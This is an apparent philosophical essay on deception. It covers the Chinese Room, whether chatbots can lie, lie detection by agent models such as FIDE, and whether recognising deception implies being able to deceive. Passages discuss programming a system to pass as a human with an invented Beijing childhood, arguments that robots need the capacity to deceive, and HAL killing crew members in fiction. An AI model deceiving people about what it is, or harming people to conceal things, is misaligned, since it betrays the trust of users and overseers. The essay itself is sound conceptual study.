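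Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul assumes she means C. S. Lewis. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who wrote an influential 1977 paper on deception, would say that Steffi has deceived him unintentionally. Many others would say only that she has misled him, because they use "mislead" for causing a false belief, intentionally or not.

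Intentional deception here means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. The deceiver need not know the truth. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her.

### Signals that mislead without a liar

Some definitions of lying leave out intention. One from 2004, quoted in the encyclopedia, counts any behaviour "the function of which is to provide others with false information". This stretches the word "lying" a long way, but it describes a real phenomenon called functional deception, in which a signal misleads its receiver to the sender's benefit, whether or not anyone intends it to.

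The blog post *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* imagines two species of firefly, one of which eats the other. When a firefly of the prey species approaches a new part of the forest, there is a 1/3 probability that a mate is there, a 1/6 probability that a predator is there, and a 1/2 probability that there is nothing of interest. At first only mates flash, so a firefly that sees a flash can be certain of finding a mate. Then a mutant predator begins to flash in the same way, and the prey fly towards it and die. The predator need not intend anything. Flashing spreads among predators because those that flash eat better and leave more offspring.

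The example becomes harder once the prey adapt. If mates and predators both always flash, the probability of a mate after a flash is

(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3,

and the probability of a predator is 1/3. So when a predator flashes, the prey's estimate that a predator is there should *rise*, from 1/6 to 1/3, which brings it closer to the truth. Fallis and Peter Lewis accept the surprising consequence that the flash is then no longer deceptive. A comment under the post suggests a better answer, which is to look at all the probabilities and not only at the one for what is actually there. The same flash also raises the estimate that a mate is there from 1/3 to 2/3. That change is in the wrong direction, and it is what brings the prey within reach.

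The room's answers could be functionally deceptive in the same way. Suppose an automatic procedure makes small random changes to the rule book, tests each version on Chinese readers, and copies the versions whose answers the most readers take for a person's. After enough rounds, the answers will be as they are *because* they mislead people, even if nobody decided that they should. Schank's group, by contrast, wanted its programs to give correct answers about restaurants, so anyone who took the output for a person's would have been misled only by accident.

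### What it takes to see through a lie

Intentional deception has a structure that can be written with a speaker S, an audience A and a proposition p:

*S believes that not-p, and S intends A to believe that p.*

This formula leaves out cases like the bridge, where the deceiver has no opinion about p. It describes the deceiver's state of mind, not whether the deception succeeds. The proposition p is whatever the audience is meant to believe, which may not be what the speaker says. When Mary talks about Valentino's illness, p is that she has not seen him this week. A recognises deception when A grasps that both parts of the formula are true of S.

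A therefore cannot recognise deception just by noticing that a statement is false, since a colleague who gives the wrong date for a meeting may have misread her diary. Noticing that the speaker doesn't believe what she is saying isn't enough either, since she may be joking or rehearsing a play. But A need not know whether p is true. If one of the guards had realised that Ibbieta thought Gris was elsewhere and wanted them to search the cemetery for nothing, he would have recognised an attempt to deceive him, even though Gris was in the cemetery.

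A joke, reputedly Freud's favourite, shows how complicated this can become. Two men are on a train from Moscow. Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel says to Pinsk. "Liar!" says Trofim. He explains that Pavel said Pinsk to make him think of Minsk, but Trofim knows Pavel is going to Pinsk. Pavel has told the truth, so on the traditional definition he is not a liar. But if Trofim is right about what Pavel wanted him to believe, he has recognised an attempted deception in which p is that Pavel is going to Minsk. To do so, he had to work out how Pavel expected him to interpret a true answer.

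Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from these. In a book quoted by Language Log, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who studied vervet monkeys, argue that to attribute knowledge or beliefs to someone else, an animal must be able to represent two different states of mind at once, its own and the other's. They also think it is clearly possible to deceive others without attributing mental states to them, as the predatory firefly does.

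Avoiding deception does not necessarily require a theory of mind either. If the predators' flashes were slightly dimmer than the mates', prey that ignored dim flashes would survive without representing what any predator wanted. They would avoid being misled but would not recognise deception in the formula's sense.

### Who fools the reader outside?

Searle says that he "can fool native Chinese speakers" in his answer to the systems reply, where he has memorised the rules. He can say this because he devised the thought experiment and knows its purpose, but the operator in it doesn't know that he has any readers to fool. The people who supply the symbols are not fooled, because they know that the operator is following a program. The person he fools must be someone else, such as a Chinese woman who has been passing notes under the door and thinks that the man inside can read them.

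The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Chinese Room describes the result more neutrally: the answers lead people outside to "mistakenly suppose" that there is a Chinese speaker in the room. This describes an error but no deceiver. Even calling them mistaken concedes something to Searle. If the woman believes that the man at the desk reads Chinese, she is wrong on almost anyone's account. But if she believes only that *something* in the room understands her, she is wrong only if the systems reply and the virtual mind reply both fail. Searle's supporters therefore cannot cite people being fooled as evidence that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

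Suppose first that the operator does not know she exists, and so does not intend her to believe that he reads Chinese. If the programmers wrote the rules to pass him off as a Chinese speaker, they intend the deception and understand Chinese, and he is like a postman who delivers a forged letter. If they only wanted good answers about hamburgers, nobody has deceived her intentionally. If running the program creates a separate Chinese-speaking mind, that mind need not be deceiving her either, because it has told her the truth about the hamburger and may know nothing about the operator.

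Under Chisholm and Feehan's broad definition, even this operator would count as a deceiver, because his answers cause her false belief. The postman would count as a deceiver too, which seems a good reason to prefer a definition that requires intention.

Now suppose that someone tells the operator, in English, that a woman outside takes him for a Chinese speaker. This amuses him, and he decides to keep her believing it. He believes that he does not know Chinese and intends her to believe that he does, so his state of mind fits the formula. Most of the definitions in the encyclopedia's entry on lying count sustaining a false belief as deception, and each answer he hands out helps to sustain hers. He is therefore deceiving her intentionally. He understands in English what he is doing, but he still does not understand any of the Chinese sentences he sends.

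But he is not lying to her. According to Chisholm and Feehan, a person states a proposition only if he believes that his words have a standard use in some language to express it. The operator may well believe that each string means something in Chinese, but he has no belief about which proposition it expresses. Like the captured soldier with his line of German poetry, he relies on appearing to know a language he cannot use. The encyclopedia gives the comparable example of wearing a police uniform when one is not a police officer, which can deceive people without stating anything.

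If the operator does not care what the woman thinks and carries on only for his wages, it is less clear that he is deceiving her. Chisholm and Feehan hold that people can also deceive by allowing someone to keep a false belief, as when an adult doesn't correct a child who believes in Santa Claus. But if deception requires aiming to produce or preserve a false belief, the indifferent operator is only failing to correct her.

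Even the amused operator has very little control over his deception. He can deceive the woman about himself, but he cannot choose to deceive her about the hamburger, because he does not know which of his answers mention it. If she asks in Chinese whether he really understands her, and an honest programmer has written rules that produce the answer "No, I am only following instructions," he will copy out this confession and push it under the door, believing that he is still deceiving her.

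### A childhood in Beijing

Suppose instead that the rule book includes a life story. When the woman asks her correspondent where he grew up, the rules produce an answer about a childhood in Beijing. The operator has never been to China and again knows nothing about the woman. He neither understands the answer nor intends her to believe it.

If the programmers wrote the life story so that she would believe it, the intention is theirs, but it is hard to say whether they have lied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people can lie to others by way of a machine, for example by entering false answers to a cash machine's questions, so the programmers' absence from the room does not excuse them. However, the "I" in "I grew up in Beijing" may refer to nobody. Chisholm and Feehan discuss a beggar who has no children and says that all his children need medical attention. On their view,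 if he believes that this is neither true nor false because he has no children, he isn't lying, although he is trying to deceive. The programmers could make the same excuse, but they would still have deceived her, since she ends up believing that a person from Beijing is writing to her.

Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century jurist, held that nobody can lie to a person who has expressly agreed to hear untruths. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing test knew that one witness would be a machine posing as a person, so by Grotius's standard nobody lied to them. But many of them still came to believe that the machine was the person, which was the aim of the experimenters' instructions.

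Cole's separate mind might be the deceiver in the Beijing case. But if the database from which it gets its beliefs presents the childhood in Beijing as its own past, then it believes what it tells the woman and is mistaken, not lying. The programmers may not have deceived this mind either, because some philosophers hold that a deceiver must work by providing evidence. On their view, a surgeon who operates on Ben's brain to make him believe that there are vampires in England has not deceived him. Programmers who write false memories directly into a mind seem to be doing much the same thing.

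But the database might also record that the program started running on Monday, and the rules might select the Beijing answer because the woman would otherwise stop believing that she was writing to a person. If that room contains a separate mind, that mind is lying. The woman would receive the same Chinese characters in either case, so she could not tell from them alone whether her correspondent was deceiving her, was sincerely mistaken or did not exist.

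*The Giant File Room* (2019), a blog post by Logos con carne, raises a similar problem about conscious experience. If someone asks the room what its experience is like, answering that it has none would reveal that it isn't a person. The post asks whether any other answer would be a lie. The room would be lying only if something in it believed that it had no experience. If Searle is right, the room has no beliefs apart from the operator's, so its claim to have experiences would be false but not a lie.

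Black (2024), in *Can AI Lie?*, reports Slavoj Žižek's view that a chatbot lies when it says it has no personal opinions, because although the content is true, the chatbot speaks as if it were a real person admitting its limits. On the traditional definition, this cannot be a lie unless the chatbot believes that it has opinions. The answer is closer to Mary's remark about Valentino, except that Mary knew what she wanted John to conclude. Black himself argues that chatbots cannot lie as humans do, because in Jacques Lacan's psychoanalytic theory the capacity to lie is evidence of an unconscious. Readers who do not accept Lacan's theory have little reason to accept this argument, although Searle would agree with its conclusion.

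### A visitor lies to the room

Suppose the waitress from the story of the burnt hamburger tries to deceive the room, writing to it in Chinese. On Monday she complains that the cook burnt a customer's hamburger and that she scraped it, untouched, into the bin. On Tuesday she writes that the customer ate every bite and left without paying, and she asks for help with a letter demanding the money. The operator follows his rules and hands back the Chinese for "You threw it away yourself. You know he didn't eat it, and you want me to think he did so that I'll help you charge him."

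Whether the waitress has lied depends on what she believes is in the room, not on what is actually there. On the traditional definition, a person can lie to a waxwork she mistakes for a human being, but not to something she believes is a robot. The waitress thinks a Chinese speaker is reading her notes, so she has lied. But she could have deceived the room only if it can have beliefs, since being deceived means ending up with a false one.

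The room's answer covers both parts of the formula, what the waitress believes and what she wants her reader to believe. A supporter of strong AI might therefore argue as follows:

1. To catch a lie, one must grasp what the speaker believes and what she wants her hearer to believe.
2. The room catches lies.
3. So the room grasps what speakers believe and want.
4. It could not grasp this from notes in Chinese without understanding them.
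5. Therefore the room understands Chinese.

This reply is not among the six that Searle named in 1980, and no one appears to have published it, though parts of it have sources. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) cites a 2017 work by Isaac and Bridewell for the view that a machine must be able to reason about others' beliefs, desires and intentions in order to deceive or to detect deception. The roboticist Hans Moravec held a view similar to another part of the reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it made sense to attribute intentionality to machines for the same reasons as to people, and noted that we also attribute to others the ability to make such attributions. The accusation against the waitress looks like an attribution of this kind.

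### More symbols to match

Searle could answer, as he did about the robot's camera, that the rules for spotting lies only give the operator more symbols to match. The rule book might require him to keep three sheets of paper, which the programmers think of as lists of what is true, what the visitor believes and what she wants, but which he sees only as Chinese characters. He copies parts of Monday's note onto them. On Tuesday a string in the new note clashes with one on the sheet of beliefs, so he follows one rule to the sheet of wishes and another to choose which characters to hand out. He does not know that the sheets are about a waitress, let alone that she has lied.

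The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* describes a dialogue game between two software agents, a Deceiver and an Interrogator who tries to find out the truth. Both have components that stand for beliefs, desires and intentions, and both can reason about their opponent's mind, an ability the handbook calls a theory of mind. Searle would say that the agents have a theory of mind only in the sense that an adding machine knows arithmetic.

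*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) supports Searle by comparing how he, in the room, would respond to a joke in Chinese and to the same joke in English. He could hand out the Chinese for "Very funny!" without being amused or knowing that there had been a joke. Similarly, if the waitress had lied to him in English, he would probably have been annoyed and trusted her less afterwards. When she lies in Chinese, he feels nothing about it, and any distrust is recorded only on the sheets.

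This shows that the operator has not seen through the lie, which a supporter of the systems reply will readily admit. The argument from catching lies has a more serious weakness, which is that "catch" is ambiguous. If catching a lie means producing a correct accusation, the second premise is true of this room, but the first is doubtful. A ticket barrier that rejects a forged ticket has caught a forgery without understanding anything about the forger, and Block's enormous table of conversations would also contain suitable accusations. If catching a lie means understanding that the speaker is trying to deceive, the first premise is true by definition, but the second assumes what Searle denies.

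A defender could restate the first premise as a claim about what is possible in practice. No list of stock lies in the rule book would have covered this waitress and her bin. Perhaps no system of manageable size could catch new lies reliably unless it kept track of what each speaker believed and wanted. This is plausible, but it concerns how the system must be organised. It does not follow that a system organised this way understands anything, and Searle and the functionalists already disagreed about that inference.

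The reply still improves on the systems reply in some respects, because it lets a functionalist describe part of the complex organisation that understanding is supposed to require. A supporter who says only that the whole system understands Chinese has not said what the system must contain. To catch the waitress, the system must distinguish what happened to the hamburger, what she believes about it, and what she wants others to believe. Schank's restaurant script did not provide for this, which is why Lehnert's example of the man who eats a hamburger without knowing that a waiter has dropped it was difficult.

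The reply also connects the symbols to something outside the room without needing the robot's camera. The waitress's beliefs affect what she writes, which changes the sheets, so the entries on the sheet of beliefs depend partly on what she actually believes. Searle would again answer that the operator receives only meaningless shapes. But if the right causal connections could make a symbol be about fire, as Fodor thought, they might also make one be about a waitress's beliefs.

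Finally, the accusation contains the words "you want *me* to think he did". Her note could not have led the operator to think anything about the hamburger, so if those words express anyone's thought, it is not the operator's. This fits Cole's argument about questions such as "Where do you live?" and has the same limitation, since it does not show that anyone has the thought.

The reply provides no new kind of evidence, since it too relies on the room's output. An accusation is more impressive than an answer about a hamburger because it is harder to produce, but Searle let his opponents assume a program as good as they liked.

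The operator who enjoys passing for a Chinese speaker can keep deceiving the waitress about himself as long as the rules work. But when he hands her the note accusing her of lying, he does not know that she has tried to deceive anyone.

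## Whether recognising deception entails being able to deceive

The operator can hand over an accusation of lying without understanding it. Someone who does understand the waitress's trick seems to know everything needed to play it. If that holds generally, anyone who can recognise deception can also deceive. This claim is weaker than the proverb that it takes a thief to catch a thief, because it is only about what people are able to do. It may still be false, because seeing how something works is often easier than doing it.

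### From the patient's plan to the doctor's

Bridewell and Isaac (2011), in *Recognizing Deception*, imagine a patient who arrives at an emergency department with a headache. The doctor asks whether he has tried something like Tylenol. He says that he is allergic to it, but that Vicodin helped last time. Vicodin combines a narcotic with acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol, so his story is inconsistent. A trusting doctor ends up with two conflicting beliefs. A suspicious doctor treats each of his statements as something he wants her to believe, and works out that if she believed them all, she would give him Vicodin.

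Having worked this out, she seems well placed to do the same thing. If she wanted Vicodin herself, she could go to a hospital where nobody knew her, complain of a headache and leave out the part about Tylenol. The argument that this is true of everyone has three premises:

1. To recognise a deception, a person must represent the deceiver's plan, including what he believes and what he wants his hearer to believe.
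2. Anyone who can think of another person as having such a plan can think of herself as having it.
3. Anyone who can represent a plan, and can reason from ends to means, can adopt it.
4. Therefore anyone who can recognise deception can deceive.

The premise about recognition does not cover systems that detect lies only in the way a ticket barrier detects forged tickets. Even people who recognise a deception may understand very little of the plan behind it. Bridewell and Isaac also discuss Münchausen by proxy, in which a carer invents or causes an illness in a child and seeks treatment for it. In their example, a mother has already taken her healthy daughter to three other doctors. A fourth might realise that she doesn't believe the girl is ill but wants him to believe it, yet have no idea why, or how she convinced the others. He would then have recognised the deception without being able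 to copy it in any detail.

An argument by the philosopher Gareth Evans supports the premise that people can apply such thoughts to themselves. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he argued that thoughts have parts that a thinker can recombine, a requirement he called the generality constraint. If the doctor can think that the patient is lying and that she herself is tired, she must also be able to think that she herself is lying. This seems right, but it shows only that she can have the thought, not that she can lie. Similarly, someone who can think that her neighbour has climbed Everest can think the same of herself, even if she is unable to climb it.

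The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about adopting plans. That premise is plausible in the doctor's case because she has already reasoned from ends to means on the patient's behalf, and would only have to do the same for a wish of her own. Unlike climbing Everest, which she would have to train for, lying usually takes no more strength or equipment than telling the truth.

### Following a performance and giving one

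Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that people act by first representing a plan. He argued that following a performance uses the same skill as performing. On his view, a spectator can follow a game of chess, rather than merely see the pieces move, because she knows how to play. Similarly, a person who can tie a clove hitch uses the same knowledge when she ties one, teaches a pupil, winces at a clumsy attempt or works out from a bad knot where somebody went wrong.

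Ryle's view fits feints particularly well. He noted that the first ten movements in tying one knot might be identical to the first ten in tying another, so an onlooker can reasonably expect the wrong knot. He wrote that feinting is the art of exploiting this possibility. An opponent who sees through a feint at cards must know both what the player seems to be doing and what he could be doing instead. The opponent therefore knows how to begin as if making one move and finish with the other.

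But the player who falls for the feint also needs skill. Ryle noted that only someone who knows the game can mistake a card player's tactics for a manoeuvre he isn't making, just as only someone who knows some Russian can take a Russian sentence in the wrong sense. Much of what a deceiver shares with the person who sees through him is therefore skill at cards or knowledge of a language, which his victims also have.

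A hearer can also discover that someone is insincere without using any skill in pretence. Ryle describes a skater who keeps insisting that the ice will hold, but stays at the edge of the pond, calls his children away from the middle and keeps an eye on the lifebelts. Anyone who knows about ice can see that he doubts it. To recognise a deception, the hearer must also realise that he wants other people to believe him, but she may do so without knowing how to sound as confident as he does.

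Ryle added that it takes less competence to appreciate a performance than to give one. A good drama critic may be a poor playwright, and pupils could not learn if they were unable to follow what they cannot yet do. But he thought some competence was necessary, and that a critic of prose must at least know how to write. Similarly, a chess commentator who loses most of her games can still play. If deceiving were like this, anyone who could recognise lies would also be able to lie, even if only badly.

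The comparison with chess fails because someone can play chess badly, but a person whose lies nobody believes has not deceived anyone. Ryle's account therefore supports the claim that people who recognise deception can *try* to deceive better than it supports the claim that they can succeed.

Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that also counts against the premise about adopting plans. Ryle thought someone could, without contradiction, be good at preaching something and bad at practising it, and he mentioned literary critics who laid down admirable rules for prose in dreadful prose. His main argument for the distinction, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, is that nobody could begin to act intelligently if every intelligent act needed an intelligent thought before it. Searle later used a similar regress to argue for the Background. On Ryle's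 view, then, someone could describe a deception completely and still lack the skill to carry it out.

### Jones at the water cooler

Isaac and Bridewell (2014), in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, describe how an artificial agent could represent a liar's state of mind. In their example, Jones mentions beside the office water cooler that Smith is about to become a vice-president. Pratt replies that Smith got the promotion by flattering the boss. Jones believes that Smith earned it. If he thinks Pratt is lying, his state of mind has three parts, where *M* stands for "Smith's promotion was on merit":

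- Jones believes that *M*.
- Jones believes that Pratt believes that *M*.
- Jones believes that Pratt has the goal that Jones believe that not-*M*.

Their framework, FIDE, stores these in models of agents, each with one compartment for beliefs and another for goals. Jones's model of himself has the same format as his model of Pratt. To represent a plan by Jones to tell Pratt the same lie, the program would only need to add the goal that Pratt believe that not-*M* to Jones's own goal compartment. Evans's claim about thoughts therefore holds by design in such a program. It would not hold if an engineer stored information about other agents in a format that had no place for the program itself.

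FIDE also assumes by default that other agents share Jones's beliefs and reason by the same rules. Jones can therefore simulate Pratt's reasoning by applying his own rules to the beliefs and goals he attributes to Pratt. This is the best support for the premise about adopting plans. If Jones detects Pratt's deception by working out what he would say if he had Pratt's goals, he already has a way to derive a lie from such goals.

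But a person might recognise deception by applying a theory of how liars behave, much as a seismologist recognises an earthquake without being able to cause one. That person could then identify a liar's plan without being able to make one. According to *What you know when you know how someone behaves*, Ryle rejected two approaches to interpreting other minds that closely resemble the modern simulation and theory accounts. So whether someone who can recognise deception can also plan it depends partly on how people recognise it, and philosophers cannot settle that by analysing the word "recognise".

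Isaac and Bridewell put more weight on motives than on the intention to deceive. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, they give the example of a used-car salesman who says that the wheels are in great condition. He may be lying, he may not know what condition they are in, or he may be telling the truth to draw attention away from the engine. In each case he is deceptive if an ulterior motive, selling the car, outranks the ordinary norm of being truthful. To recognise the deception, a buyer has to represent both the motive and the norm.

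In 2017, when Bridewell published a co-written chapter arguing that robots need to be able to deceive, he told Gizmodo that "recognising or engaging in" deception requires a theory of mind, the ability to represent ulterior motives, and the ability to represent the norms that those motives override. He called these capacities necessary but did not say that they were enough, so a robot that can detect ulterior motives may still be unable to deceive. Similarly, a conductor and a violinist both need to read music, but the conductor may not be able to play the violin. FIDE has no procedure for choosing what to say, and its designers claimed only that its features suffice for detecting deception.

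*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025) separates these requirements more explicitly. It lists theory of mind among the capabilities that let a system perceive an opportunity to deceive, and treats planning and performance, which includes persuasion, as further preconditions. An engineer could build a robot with the first but not the others. Isaac gave Gizmodo a fictional example, the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He said HAL kills members of the crew because nobody had programmed it *how* to lie, so it could not simply keep the mission's purpose from them. Yet HAL reads the astronauts' lips when they try to hide a conversation from it. If Isaac is right about the film, HAL is much better at recognising concealment than at practising it.

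### Blushing, honesty and silence

People can fail to deceive for reasons unrelated to understanding. Krstić (2021), in *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, discusses lies exposed by signs such as blushing. A woman who turns scarlet whenever she lies could see through other people's lies, but nobody who knows her and is looking at her would believe hers. She may still deceive the same people by letter, and she can deceive a stranger who takes the blush for shyness. Her ability to deceive therefore depends on how she communicates and on what her hearer knows.

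Another woman says that she is too honest to lie. In the Gizmodo interview, Isaac considers a murderer who demands that a robot tell him where his intended victim is. If the murderer asks this woman instead and she sends him the wrong way, she was able to lie all along and had never wanted to. If she refuses on principle, she is unwilling to lie, and her refusal does not show whether she could have. But she might decide to send him the wrong way and then find that she cannot say the words, as some people decide to jump from a diving board and then find that they cannot move. In that case she is unable to lie, at least to him, however well she understands what lying would involve.

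The clearest counterexample is a patient so paralysed that he cannot even move his eyes. A nurse tells him that he is looking much better today. He can tell from her voice that she doesn't believe it and wants to cheer him up. He has recognised a deception but cannot deceive anyone. The conclusion that everyone who can recognise deception can deceive is therefore false if it refers to what people can actually do.

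A defender of the entailment can answer that the patient has lost only the means of expressing himself. If engineers give him a device that turns his brain signals into speech, he can tell the nurse that he feels better so that she will stop worrying. He would have to learn to use the device, but he would not have to learn anything more about deception. The same test applies to a robot that never lies. If removing a single rule would let it lie fluently, it already had the ability and the rule was blocking it. If its engineers would first have to give it a way to plan what it says, it could only recognise lies.

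### The ski instructor

The patient may have kept a kind of know-how while he could not communicate. Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, discusses Stanley and Williamson's (2001) example of a ski instructor who knows how to perform a complex stunt but cannot perform it. Later philosophers named him Pat and supposed that he had taught the stunts for twenty years, to pupils who went on to the Olympics, without ever managing them himself. When researchers described Pat to 190 people, 81 per cent judged that he knew how to do the stunts but was unable to do them.

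Stanley and Williamson think that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way is a way to do it. On this view, the doctor in the emergency department knows how to get Vicodin by deception, because she knows of a way to do it. The premise about adopting plans requires this kind of knowledge. But they also point out that "knows how to" can mean several things, including knowing how *one* could do something and knowing how one could do it *oneself*.

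Barker uses this distinction against them. She argues that Pat knows how one could do the stunts, but not how he himself could. If only his broken skis prevent him, he has the ability but lacks the equipment. If severe arthritis prevents him, the way he teaches is not a way for him to do them. Barker concludes that knowing how, in the sense philosophers have been arguing about, requires ability.

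The distinction is useful for thinking about deception whichever side is right about the phrase "knowing how". Someone who has seen through a lie knows at least one way a person could deceive another, perhaps only in outline, but it doesn't follow that she could use it herself. The woman who blushes could know exactly what the patient in the emergency department should have said, and still fail if she said it to a doctor who knew her.

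The ability to deceive is also distinct from the opportunity to do so. A practised swindler alone on a desert island has nobody to deceive, but he keeps his ability, just as Pat would if his skis broke. He would also keep it if he reformed and no longer wanted to cheat anyone.

So the argument shows that a person who recognises deception can conceive of deceiving and knows how one could do it. If she also reasons about her own goals the way she reasons about the deceiver's, she can plan a deception. The argument does not show that she has the nerve or self-control to carry it out, that she will meet anyone she could fool, or that she would want to deceive anyone.

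### The guard and the burglar

Whether a speaker can deceive also depends on her hearer, even if she understands deception perfectly and has complete control of her face. Suppose a guard knows that a jewel is in room A. A burglar knows only that it is in room A or room B, and thinks the two equally likely. He asks the guard which room it is in, and he has time to search only one before the police arrive.

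If the guard lies 10 per cent of the time and he believes whatever she says, she will send him to the wrong room in 10 per cent of cases. Lying 90 per cent of the time would mislead him far more often if he went on believing her. But if he knows how often she lies, he will do the opposite of what she says and find the jewel in 90 per cent of cases, as often as when she lied only 10 per cent of the time.

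| How often the guard lies | He goes to the wrong room if he believes her | He goes to the wrong room if he reverses her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

More generally, let *q* be the probability that she lies and *t* the probability that he goes to the room she names. If he decides whether to trust her independently of whether she is lying this time, the probability that he goes to the wrong room is

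*tq* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*).

The first part covers the cases where he believes a lie, and the second covers those where he disbelieves the truth. A burglar who knows *q* can keep this probability to one half or less by believing her when *q* is below one half and reversing her answer when it is above. Her best strategy against him is to lie exactly half the time. He will then go to the wrong room half the time, as he would if she said nothing and he tossed a coin.

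The guard understands deception equally well, and lies with equal skill, in every row of the table. When she lies 90 per cent of the time, she nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, depending only on what the burglar expects. In the Gizmodo interview, Bridewell rejects the idea that deceivers put false beliefs into people's heads, because hearers are "never forced to believe" what they are told and can weigh its source.

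If the guard realises that the burglar is going to reverse her answer, she can also send him to room B by truthfully saying that the jewel is in room A. Like Pavel in the joke about Pinsk, she would be telling the truth to someone who expects a lie, though she would be doing it to mislead him. To plan this, she must represent what he believes about her as well as about the jewel. Oey, Schachner and Vul argue in *Designing good deception* that adept liars generally do something similar. On their account, people weigh what they could gain from a lie against how plausible it will be, and assume that their partner is also reasoning about what would serve his own interests.

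The ability to recognise deception may help the guard deceive the burglar, because she knows from experience what makes her suspicious when she is the one asking. But she cannot work out from that experience what this burglar has heard about her. If he has spoken to three other burglars whom she sent to the wrong room, she may fail to deceive him because she does not know this, even though she understands deception as well as anyone.

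### Stripes, rules and swindlers

Misleading others does not require recognising deception either. IEEE Spectrum describes camouflage and animal mimicry as deceptive acts, and many harmless hoverflies have the yellow and black stripes of wasps, which lead some birds to leave them alone. A hoverfly does not need to know that it looks like a wasp or what a bird believes. Its stripes are functional deception, like the predatory firefly's flash.

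Ryle's example of a drunken chess player helps explain what the hoverfly lacks. The drunkard makes the one move that upsets his opponent's plan, but spectators will attribute it to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, he could not explain it, and he would probably not repeat it in the same position. Unlike the drunkard's move, the hoverfly's stripes work repeatedly. But if the birds in its garden learned to tell hoverflies from wasps, the fly could not try another disguise. Löwenstein, in *Know-how as Competence*, interprets Ryle as holding that know-how is the ability to do something well because one is guided by an understanding of what it takes. On this interpretation, the hoverfly misleads birds without knowing how to.

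The operator who has never heard of the woman outside misleads her without planning to, as the hoverfly misleads birds. Unlike the fly, he could understand a plan to deceive if someone explained it in English, and recognise one if a colleague boasted of it in English. That would not help him recognise the waitress's lie in Chinese.

Intentional deception is more closely connected with recognition. A swindler who sells a bridge he doesn't own must represent his own belief that he doesn't own it, and intend the buyer to believe that he does. By Evans's reasoning, he can also think that somebody else has a plan like this. But recognising a deception also requires evidence about the other person, which he may overlook. For example, he may be too absorbed in his own scheme to notice that the buyer is paying with forged banknotes.

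### Telling the truth as preparation for lying

The strongest version of the entailment that survives these cases comes from comparing deception with honest telling. A hotel receptionist who tells a guest that breakfast is at seven believes it and intends him to believe it. If she wanted him to miss breakfast, she could still believe that it was at seven but intend him to believe that it was at nine. In both cases she has a belief about breakfast and an aim about what the guest believes. A person who can tell people things on purpose therefore already does most of what intentional deception requires. If she also recognises deception in others, she understands that a speaker can intend a listener to believe something the speaker thinks is false.

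This suggests the following principle:

*Anyone who can recognise deception by grasping the deceiver's plan, who can tell people things on purpose, and whose goals can determine what she says, can try to deceive.*

The doctor, the guard and the woman who blushes all meet these conditions and can try to deceive, although the last will often fail. The woman who refuses on principle to lie to the murderer also meets them, because they concern ability rather than willingness. The paralysed patient does not meet them until he has a device for speaking.

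The condition about goals is necessary because a system that can tell people things may not meet it. FIDE represents truthfulness as the goal of uttering a statement only if the speaker believes it, and another goal can override this one. An engineer could instead build a robot that can assert only sentences stored among its beliefs. Such a robot could tell Jones that Smith had earned his promotion, that Pratt knew this, and that Pratt wanted Jones to think otherwise. It could even store a description of the lie needed to mislead Pratt in return, but it could not tell that lie. People are not restricted in this way. A child who can say "There's a dragon under the bed" in a game can already say things she does not believe, and she needs only a different aim to lie.

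## Evidence from children and adults

Many three-year-olds cannot mislead a rival even when telling the truth means losing a sweet. They want the sweet and happily say false things in play, so they seem to have what a simple lie requires. If some of them also understand what deceiving the rival would involve, those children can recognise deception but not practise it.

### The treat in the window

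In 1991 the psychologist James Russell and colleagues introduced a test called the windows task. A child sits in front of two boxes, one of which holds a treat. Each box has a window that only the child can see through. An opponent opens whichever box the child points to and keeps the treat if it is there, so the child wins it only by pointing to the empty box. Four-year-olds generally manage this. Three-year-olds tend to point to the box with the treat, lose it, and do the same on the next trial.

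In *Ruse and Representations* (1992), Joan Peskin gave children a rival who always took whatever they said they wanted. To keep a favourite, a child had to name something else or say nothing. Older preschoolers were much better at this than three-year-olds, who tended to keep saying what they really wanted.

Perhaps three-year-olds fail to point to the empty box because they don't understand that people can believe false things, and so cannot see what pointing there would achieve. If so, they would not recognise another person's deception either, and their failure would not count against the claim that anyone who recognises deception can deceive.

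The rival explanation is weak inhibition, or difficulty holding back an automatic action. According to *The Role of Executive Functions in Social Cognition among Children*, the child has to keep the rules in mind while suppressing the urge to point at the treat. Only this explanation allows that she might know how to fool her opponent and still point at it.

Psychologists usually test for the concept with a false-belief task. In one version, a child discovers that a tube of Smarties contains pencils, and the experimenter asks what a friend who has not looked inside will expect to find. A child who answers "pencils" has not allowed for the friend's false belief. Russell's group found that children who did well on a false-belief task also tended to do well on the windows task. Children who fail both tasks could lack the concept, or they could have weak inhibition, because answering "Smarties"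 also requires a child to hold back what she knows is in the tube.

Changing how children give the misleading signal is a better way to separate the explanations. Stephanie Carlson, Louis Moses and Hollie Hix reported in 1998 that three-year-olds misled an opponent more often with an arrow than with a finger. Children have pointed at things they want since infancy but have no such habit with arrows, so the arrow gave them less to suppress. Some of the children who failed to mislead by pointing must therefore have known at least that a wrong signal would help them, whether or not they thought about what the opponent would believe.

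Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues (2015) found evidence for the other side in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*. They selected three-year-olds who did not lie in a hiding game, even though lying would have won them a treat. Some then had training about mental states, such as beliefs, and others about physical concepts. The children trained on mental states began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month. The others were significantly less inclined to lie.

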